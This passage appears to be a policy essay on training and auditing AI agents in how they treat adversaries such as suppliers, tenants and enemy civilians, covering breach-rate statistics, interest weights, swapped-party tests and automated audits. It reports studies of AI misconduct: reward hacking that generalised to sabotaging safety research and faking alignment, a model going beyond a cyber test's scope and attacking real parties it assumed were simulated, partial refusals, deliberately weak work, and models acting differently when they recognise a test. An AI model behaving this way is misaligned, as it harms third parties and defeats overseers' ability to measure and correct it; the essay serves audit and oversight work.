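In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to sabotage safety research and pretend to share its developers' aims. When the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in those tasks, the model still cheated, but the other misconduct fell by 75–90%. A military developer could use the same method to train a model in lawful deception, by stating in each training case that decoys are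 permitted in that exercise and why. The method would be a poor way to train a purchasing agent that should never invent quotes, because the agent would still learn to invent them, and a principal could later get it to do so by telling it that this is allowed.

Removing the reward is better for conduct that the rule always forbids. A developer can discard every training attempt in which the model won by lying, or score it below any honest attempt, even one that ended in a bad deal. The developer should also mix ordinary tasks into the training and compare the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks before and after. If a model trained to deal with hostile suppliers becomes curt with customers or misleads its own user about its work, the training has affected behaviour it was not meant to change.

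### Concern that turns into disloyalty

Training a model to spare its adversary can also go too far. A model rewarded for easing a supplier's terms may learn to seek the supplier's approval, and start to reveal its principal's limit or hint that the price is flexible. Either behavior would fail on PrincipalBench. An agent that believes too much of what it hears can lose its principal money, as Opus 4.8 did with fraudulent wholesalers in Andon Labs' simulation, although nothing suggests that it was trying to be kind.

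Simulated training can teach an agent to care about its adversaries without being gullible, because the developer knows the truth about every simulated party. The reward should count a supplier's actual loss, not the loss it claims. Some simulated suppliers should exaggerate their losses and others should not mention them. The agent then does best by looking for evidence, asking sensible questions and sparing those who would really be hurt. The training should also include cases where the right concession is one the agent has no authority to make, so that it learns to refer these to its principal.

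Opponents can also pose as people whom the rule protects. Suppose 1,000 tenants are behind on their rent, and 100 of them are so ill that moving now would cost them $5,000 each. Another 180 would falsely claim to be ill, so only 36% of the 280 claims are true. Giving a tenant an extra month costs the landlord $500. For simplicity, assume the extra month helps only those who are ill. The landlord's agent gives the tenants' interests a weight of 0.25.

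| Policy | Cost to the landlord | Weighted benefit to ill tenants | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every claim | $0 | $0 | 0 |
| Believe every claim | $140,000 | $125,000 | −15,000 |
| Ask for a doctor's note, at $20 per claim | $55,600 | $125,000 | 69,400 |

The simulation has to include ways to check a claim, such as doctors' notes and court records, or the agent will learn to refuse everyone, including the 100 who are ill. Recent models need practice at checking, because Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperated with unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5, and a false claim to protected status exploits the same weakness. A tag like Li and Shi's would be a further safeguard. Once someone has confirmed that a tenant is ill or has no lawyer, the deploying organisation's software can attach that status to her messages in a form she can't write herself.

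A model shouldn't demand proof of an adversary's claim when wrongly rejecting it would be fatal. A soldier with raised hands can't prove he is surrendering, so a military model should learn to treat an apparent surrender as real and refer it to a commander. Some enemies will abuse this, but killing someone by faking surrender is already a crime, and a model trained to doubt every surrender would help kill people who were really surrendering.

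## Auditing how a model treats the other side

A developer who trains a model to accept every apparent surrender, or to give a supplier's losses a weight of 0.25, may still not know whether the model does so. An audit runs the finished model through many cases and records what it does in each. The auditor should first test limits, such as the rule on surrender, because one breach can do more harm than a slightly wrong weight. The auditor then estimates the weight, checks whether it depends on who the adversary is, and confirms that the model still serves its principal.

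### Counting breaches

An auditor needs separate test cases for each limit on how a model may treat the other side. To test a ban on invented quotes, the auditor can give a purchasing agent a record of the prices it has paid and a supplier who would match a rival offer, then compare every figure in the agent's emails with the record. Suppose the agent completes 300 such negotiations without inventing a quote. If it invents one in a fraction *p* of all negotiations, the chance of seeing none in 300 is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%, which would still allow about 100 invented quotes in 10,000 negotiations.

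A single breach in 300 trials raises this upper limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a breach. The trials also have to differ. If the auditor runs 30 scenarios ten times each and the agent always does the same thing in each scenario, the 300 runs count as only 30 trials, and the upper limit is nearly 10%.

An auditor learns more from trials that tempt the agent to lie than from typical ones. Suppose the agent would gain from inventing a quote in only 200 of the 10,000 negotiations, and never invents one in the rest. If the auditor runs 300 tempting trials and finds no breach, the upper limit is 1% of those 200 negotiations, or two invented quotes. The same result from 300 typical trials would put the limit at 100. The auditor can make a trial more tempting by giving the agent a savings target it has almost reached, or a supplier who can't check the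 claim.

Some breaches also go unnoticed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its evaluations. It checked the monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, but still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. If a monitor catches 80% of breaches and detects none in 300 trials, the true breach rate could still be about 1.25%.

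Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one of the institute's tests, which led to real breaches in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had real internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected outside people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate for this set-up could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

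Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the task in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. An auditor should therefore count the breach regardless of the model's excuse, and never accept a model's description of its own limits in place of a test.

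The institute also runs trials that start partway through a task, after invented earlier steps in which the model seems to have begun sabotaging safety research. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 continued the sabotage in 1% of these trials and Claude Mythos Preview in 7%. An auditor could adapt this for a purchasing agent by inserting a false quote into the agent's earlier emails and having the supplier ask for the quote in writing. This would test whether the agent defends a lie it finds in its own records, which it may do even if it never starts one.

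### Estimating the weight

To measure the interest weight, the auditor needs choices in which every option is within the limits. Suppose a manufacturer's contract lets it cancel an order without notice, and cancelling would save it $100. The supplier is about to retire, so the manufacturer's agent has nothing to gain by sparing him. The auditor raises the supplier's loss from zero until the agent stops cancelling. If the agent stops once the loss exceeds $400, its *w* is about 100/400, or 0.25.

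Actual results are less consistent because a language model's output is partly random, so the same prompt can lead to different decisions. Suppose 20 runs at each level of loss produce these results.

| Supplier's loss | Runs in which the agent cancels |
|---|---|
| $0 | 20 |
| $200 | 19 |
| $300 | 16 |
| $400 | 10 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $800 | 0 |

A simple way to describe such a pattern is

chance of cancelling = Φ((*G* − *wL*)/*s*)

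where *G* is the principal's gain, *L* is the adversary's loss, *s* is the size of the random variation, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. The chance is 50% when *wL* equals *G*. Here that happens at a loss of $400, so *w* is again 0.25. But an agent that really cancels 30% or 70% of the time could also produce ten cancellations in 20 runs. The halfway point could therefore lie anywhere from about $330 to $470, which puts *w* between 0.21 and 0.30. Running more trials near the halfway point would narrow this range.

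The auditor needs to measure how often the agent cancels across a range of supplier losses, as well as find the loss at which it cancels half the time. An agent might ignore the supplier in half of its runs and be fully impartial in the other half. It would then cancel 50% of the time whether the loss was $200, $400 or $4,000. An auditor who tested only $400 would report a weight of 0.25, even though the agent never uses that weight in any run.

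The test should also vary the gain. If cancelling saves $1,000 instead of $100, an agent with a weight of 0.25 should accept a supplier's loss of up to $4,000. If it still stops at $400, it is applying a cap on harm, and no single value of *w* describes it. The trials with no loss to the supplier check for general caution. An agent that refuses to cancel in 30% of those trials has some other reason for refusing, so the auditor should look for the loss at which cancellations fall to 35%, half the 70% rate when the supplier loses nothing.

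### Wording, money and lives

Small changes in a prompt can affect an audit's results more than the agent's attitude to suppliers does. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) cites research in which formatting alone shifted models' answers by up to 76 percentage points. It also repeats an experiment on the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a runaway trolley to kill one person instead of five. The original prompt used the question "Should I pull the lever?", always listed the answers in the order "Yes or No", and named the dilemma without describing it. With a prompt that avoided these problems, GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning models all gave the utilitarian answer, to divert the trolley, 99–100% of the time, so the apparent moral difference between them had come from the prompt.

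An auditor should write each case in several ways. For example, the case can say that a supplier who expected $1,000 will "lose $400" or "still receive $600", and it can list the option to cancel first or last. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) makes similar changes to a choice between medical treatment programmes, and compares the principles a model states with what it picks in a specific situation. The audit should report the lowest and highest weights across wordings. If an agent has a *w* of 0.4 in one wording and 0.1 in another, the average of 0.25 overstates the weight it gives to a supplier whose case is worded the second way.

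An auditor who measures a model's weight in dollars can't assume that the same weight applies to lives. Even with money, a model that cares equally about everyone's welfare will appear to give a poor supplier more weight than a rich one, because a dollar matters more to the poor one. When lives are at stake, the minimum protections rule out many options altogether, and the model may not compare the remaining options by adding up deaths.

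An auditor can test how a planning system treats the other side by giving it repeated choices between an air strike and a ground raid. Suppose the strike saves two soldiers, and the system switches to the raid once the strike would kill more than five extra civilians. That implies a weight of 0.4 for each civilian, compared with 1 for a soldier. At the same weight, if the strike saves 20 soldiers, the system should switch at 50 extra civilians. A system that switches at ten is giving each civilian a weight of 2, and its designer has to decide whether that extra caution about large attacks is intended or a mistake.

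### Swapping the parties

An auditor can test whether the weight depends on who the adversary is by running each case twice with one fact changed, such as the adversary's name or nationality. Suppose an auditor varies the nationality of the civilians near a target in 400 pairs of cases. The system makes the same decision in 370 pairs. In 22, it approves the strike only when the civilians come from country A, and in 8, only when they come from country B. The overall approval rates differ by just 3.5 percentage points. But if nationality made no difference, the 30 changed decisions should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. The auditor should also run some identical prompts twice to see how often decisions change when the facts stay the same.

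A separate test is to swap sides on the same facts, so that the model acts for the landlord in one run and for the tenant in the next. It should give the adversary's interests the same weight both times unless the rule justifies a difference, for instance because only the landlord has a lawyer.

Replacing Iran with Israel in a scenario also changes the weapons, alliances and history that a model associates with the conflict. An auditor can therefore start with invented countries and then add real ones. If the model treats the two sides differently only when they have real names, a person has to judge whether it is using a relevant fact or showing a bias. Removing names may not hide the setting, since the models in WARBENCH still refused scenarios from some conflicts and not others when names were left out.

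Audits should also swap languages. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8's answers to contested political questions can shift towards the view most associated with the language of the request. The model's willingness to help with some sensitive requests can also depend on which country it infers the user is in. A military customer that tests a system only in English may therefore miss how it treats the same village when the reports are in Arabic.

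### How models trade lives between groups

The best-known attempt to measure such preferences comes from researchers led by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave models pairs of outcomes, asked which state of the world they would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a habit of picking the first option would show up as a 50% split. They then assumed that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean, *μ*, with variance *σ*². On this assumption, a model prefers *x* to *y* with probability

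Φ((*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*))/√(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)))

and the researchers chose the means and variances that best fitted its answers. To compare countries, they varied the number of lives, *N*, and fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* for each country. An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility.

GPT-4o's answers implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. They also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones, although asking the model outright may produce a denial of any such preference. The largest models' answers were much more consistent than chance. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C and C to A, compared with the 25% that random choices would produce.

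Consistent answers can still mislead if the question forces a preference. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) had GPT-4o compare lives from different countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and then on a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint. The model favoured some countries on the first scale but consistently rated all lives as equal on the second. When a model with no real preference has to answer "A" or "B", a faint association with a country's name may decide its answer every time.

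This is a strong objection to treating forced choices between equal numbers of people as evidence of contempt for Americans. It is a weaker objection to the exchange rate, because a model that favoured Japan only to break ties would still save two Americans over one Japanese person. The model may also have given equal ratings because training taught it to. An auditor can address both problems by offering a neutral option and varying the numbers.

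The logarithmic curve is another reason for caution. It makes going from 10 lives to 20 worth as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each extra life in the larger group counts for a hundredth as much. Unless *a* is the same for both countries, the exchange rate also changes with the number of lives, so a single figure such as ten to one may not hold for the numbers in an actual decision.

Later research casts doubt on how stable these preferences are and how much influence they have. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the countries a model prefers change with its deployment setting. An auditor should therefore run the test with the system prompt that the deploying organisation will use. The study also assigns "no change" a utility of zero in every setting, which is useful for an audit because the interest weight also compares each act with doing nothing.

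*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether a model's fitted preferences about religions, animals, countries and policies affect how well it works. Judges compared 8,400 pairs of outputs without knowing which output came with the outcome the model preferred. The preferred outcome did not reliably lead to better work, even though the pairs included large differences in fitted utility. This is some reassurance that a model won't work harder to save people from a favoured country. It doesn't rule out a bias in choosing between plans, since a planning system could draft two plans equally well and still recommend the one that spares the favoured country. Testing for that bias requires cases from the system's own work with the countries swapped.

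### Testing loyalty as well

A model that refused every request would pass all these tests, because it would never breach a limit and would treat every nationality alike. The auditor should pair each request that the rule forbids with a similar one that it allows, such as an eviction notice with the amount missing and one with complete rent records. This matters because some models refused many requests on PrincipalBench.

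Audits need to count partial refusals too. When the UK institute gave Opus 4.8 harmless safety-research tasks, the model almost never refused outright, but it partially refused 14.1% of the time. Mythos Preview partially refused 33.3% of the time. A purchasing agent might similarly agree to negotiate and then leave out half of its principal's demands.

Deliberately weak work is hard to detect. An auditor can ask a model working for a landlord to write the same letter to a tenant twice, once with a note in the file that she is seriously ill, and have people compare the letters without knowing which is which. The model's rule for weighing the tenant's interests may justify offering her more time if she is ill. But if the letter written with the note argues the landlord's case badly, and the model hasn't said that it is holding back, it is deceiving the landlord.

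The auditor should set the pass marks before seeing any results, because an organisation that likes having a profitable agent will otherwise be tempted to lower the marks to fit the results. A purchasing agent might have to complete 3,000 negotiations in which inventing a quote would help it, without ever doing so. It might also have to give the other side's interests a weight between 0.2 and 0.3 in every wording of the test, and carry out at least 95% of legitimate requests.

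### Automated audits

Automated behavioural audits make it practical to test a model in thousands of realistic negotiations, which few organisations could run by hand. One model, the investigator, tests another, the target. The auditor writes a short seed instruction, such as "Find out whether the target will mislead a tenant who has no lawyer." The investigator writes the target's system prompt, plays the landlord and the tenant, and makes up the results of any tools the target uses. It can also rewind the conversation and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for qualities such as deception.

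Anthropic used about 1,300 seed instructions to audit Opus 4.8, and had two investigators pursue each one. The non-profit Meridian Labs maintains Petri, an open-source tool that works in a similar way and can compare models from different companies. Meridian and UK AISI ran Petri on Opus 4.8 with 346 seeds and averaged the scores of three judges, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Petri's standard scores are not enough to measure how a model treats an adversary. The six that Anthropic published for Opus 4.8 include deception of the user but not of anyone else, so a lie to a supplier could affect only the general score for misaligned behaviour. Averages can also hide rare breaches. If 99 transcripts score 1 out of 10 for deception and one scores 10, the average is 1.09. An auditor should add seeds and scores for the other side's treatment, and report the number of breaches next to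 the average.

AI judges can miss the same problems as the target model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that Anthropic's evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model being audited, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Using judges from several companies helps, but they may all have learned from similar text. People should also grade a random sample of transcripts, including ones the judges passed.

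### Models that recognise tests

The main weakness of these audits is that models can often tell they are being audited. UK AISI found that Opus 4.8, when asked, could tell real deployment data from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. Drawing on pre-release tests, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving system are weakening.

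A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines both how well models can distinguish tests from deployment and how readily they do so. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the older Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so an auditor who searched its reasoning for the word "test" would have missed most cases.

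There is early evidence that Claude Fable 5.2 can behave differently when it recognises a test. In the blog post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut cheating from 34% to 7%, compared with a fall from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is general, an audit that the model recognises could measure only about a fifth of the true breach rate.

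*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that Anthropic, in its own audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts. But the company published little about how much, or in which direction, that awareness changed the model's behaviour.

A model that suspects it is being tested could treat its adversaries better or worse than it otherwise would. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that removing awareness of the test increases covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduces that behaviour. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may also comply more readily with harmful requests if nothing real seems to be at stake. An agent may treat a supplier generously because it thinks someone is watching, or press him harder because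 it thinks he doesn't exist. An auditor therefore can't correct the results with a fixed safety margin.

More realistic cases are a better answer. Opus 4.8 easily recognised Anthropic's fully simulated conversations as tests, but had more trouble recognising sessions that continued real coding work on an isolated computer. A law firm can similarly run a new model on last year's files and compare the letters it writes with what the firm knows about each case, without sending the letters. The auditor can also repeat peralice's comparison by running each case with and without a line that announces a test. A large gap between the two breach counts means that neither is reliable.

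Researchers with access to the model's internals can also suppress the signals inside it that are associated with test awareness and check whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8 and found only modest changes.

### Who can audit, and with what access

A developer knows its model best, but it has a commercial interest in good audit results and may not know how customers use the model. Anthropic, for example, could not see the Pentagon's prompts. The deploying organisation has the prompts and the case files, but it benefits when the model gives adversaries' interests too little weight. An outside evaluator is therefore the natural choice of auditor, provided that both organisations give it enough access.

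Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need "white-box" access to a model's internal activity, because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR named test recognition as its main concern, and rated its agreement as "Uncertain" on the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

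An evaluator auditing how a model treats adversaries needs to see the system prompt, even with white-box access to the model, because the deploying organisation may have set the weight given to adversaries' interests there. The evaluator also needs a log of real decisions. For each decision, the log should record the options the system considered, its estimates of each side's gains and losses, the limits that applied, the model version and the person who approved the result. Neither the model nor the department that uses it should be able to edit the log.

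Such a log lets an auditor check the weight in real work, where there is no test for the agent to recognise. If an agent accepted a gain of $1,000 that it expected to cost a supplier $6,000, it gave the supplier's loss a weight below one sixth. If the organisation had set the weight at 0.25, the agent broke the rule. The auditor also has to compare a sample of the agent's estimates with what suppliers actually lost, because an agent that underestimates every loss will appear to follow the rule.

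Armed forces already have a legal duty to review some of these systems. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol but has reviewed new weapons under its own policy since the 1970s.

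These reviews cover only part of what an audit should. Software that only proposes targets may not count as a means or method of warfare, and a state that decides it doesn't may skip the review. Reviewers ask whether a use would be unlawful, so a system that gives enemy civilians very little weight could pass as long as its attacks are not clearly disproportionate. The state carries out the review itself and doesn't have to publish it. A language model can change with every update, so a review of last year's version is weak evidence about the current one. At a minimum, each update should go through the breach tests again before anyone uses it in an operation.

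Some secrecy is reasonable, since an enemy who knew the test cases could learn which deceptions work on the system. The cases should also stay secret from the developer, which might otherwise train the model to pass them. But inspectors with security clearance, who report to a legislature instead of the military command, could run the tests and publish the breach rates without revealing the cases.

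People on the other side often know about harm that tests and logs miss, but they may not know that an AI system was involved. A debt collector could disclose the system's involvement in its letters and name a person who can correct mistakes and has access to the log. That person should answer to someone other than the manager whose targets depend on collecting the debt. A complaint should pause only irreversible steps, because debtors would complain just to gain time if it paused the whole case. Civilians in a war usually have to complain to the army that attacked them. Barakat, the survivor of the strike at Barisha, did so without success. An independent body with access to the targeting log could at least check whether the system had recorded any evidence that his vehicle was hostile.

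Complaints undercount the harm because many people never learn that they had grounds for one. An auditor can correct for this by contacting a random sample of the people affected. If a company has sued 10,000 people and eight of a random 200 owe nothing, about 400 of the lawsuits were probably filed against people who owe nothing, though the number could be anywhere from about 200 to 770.
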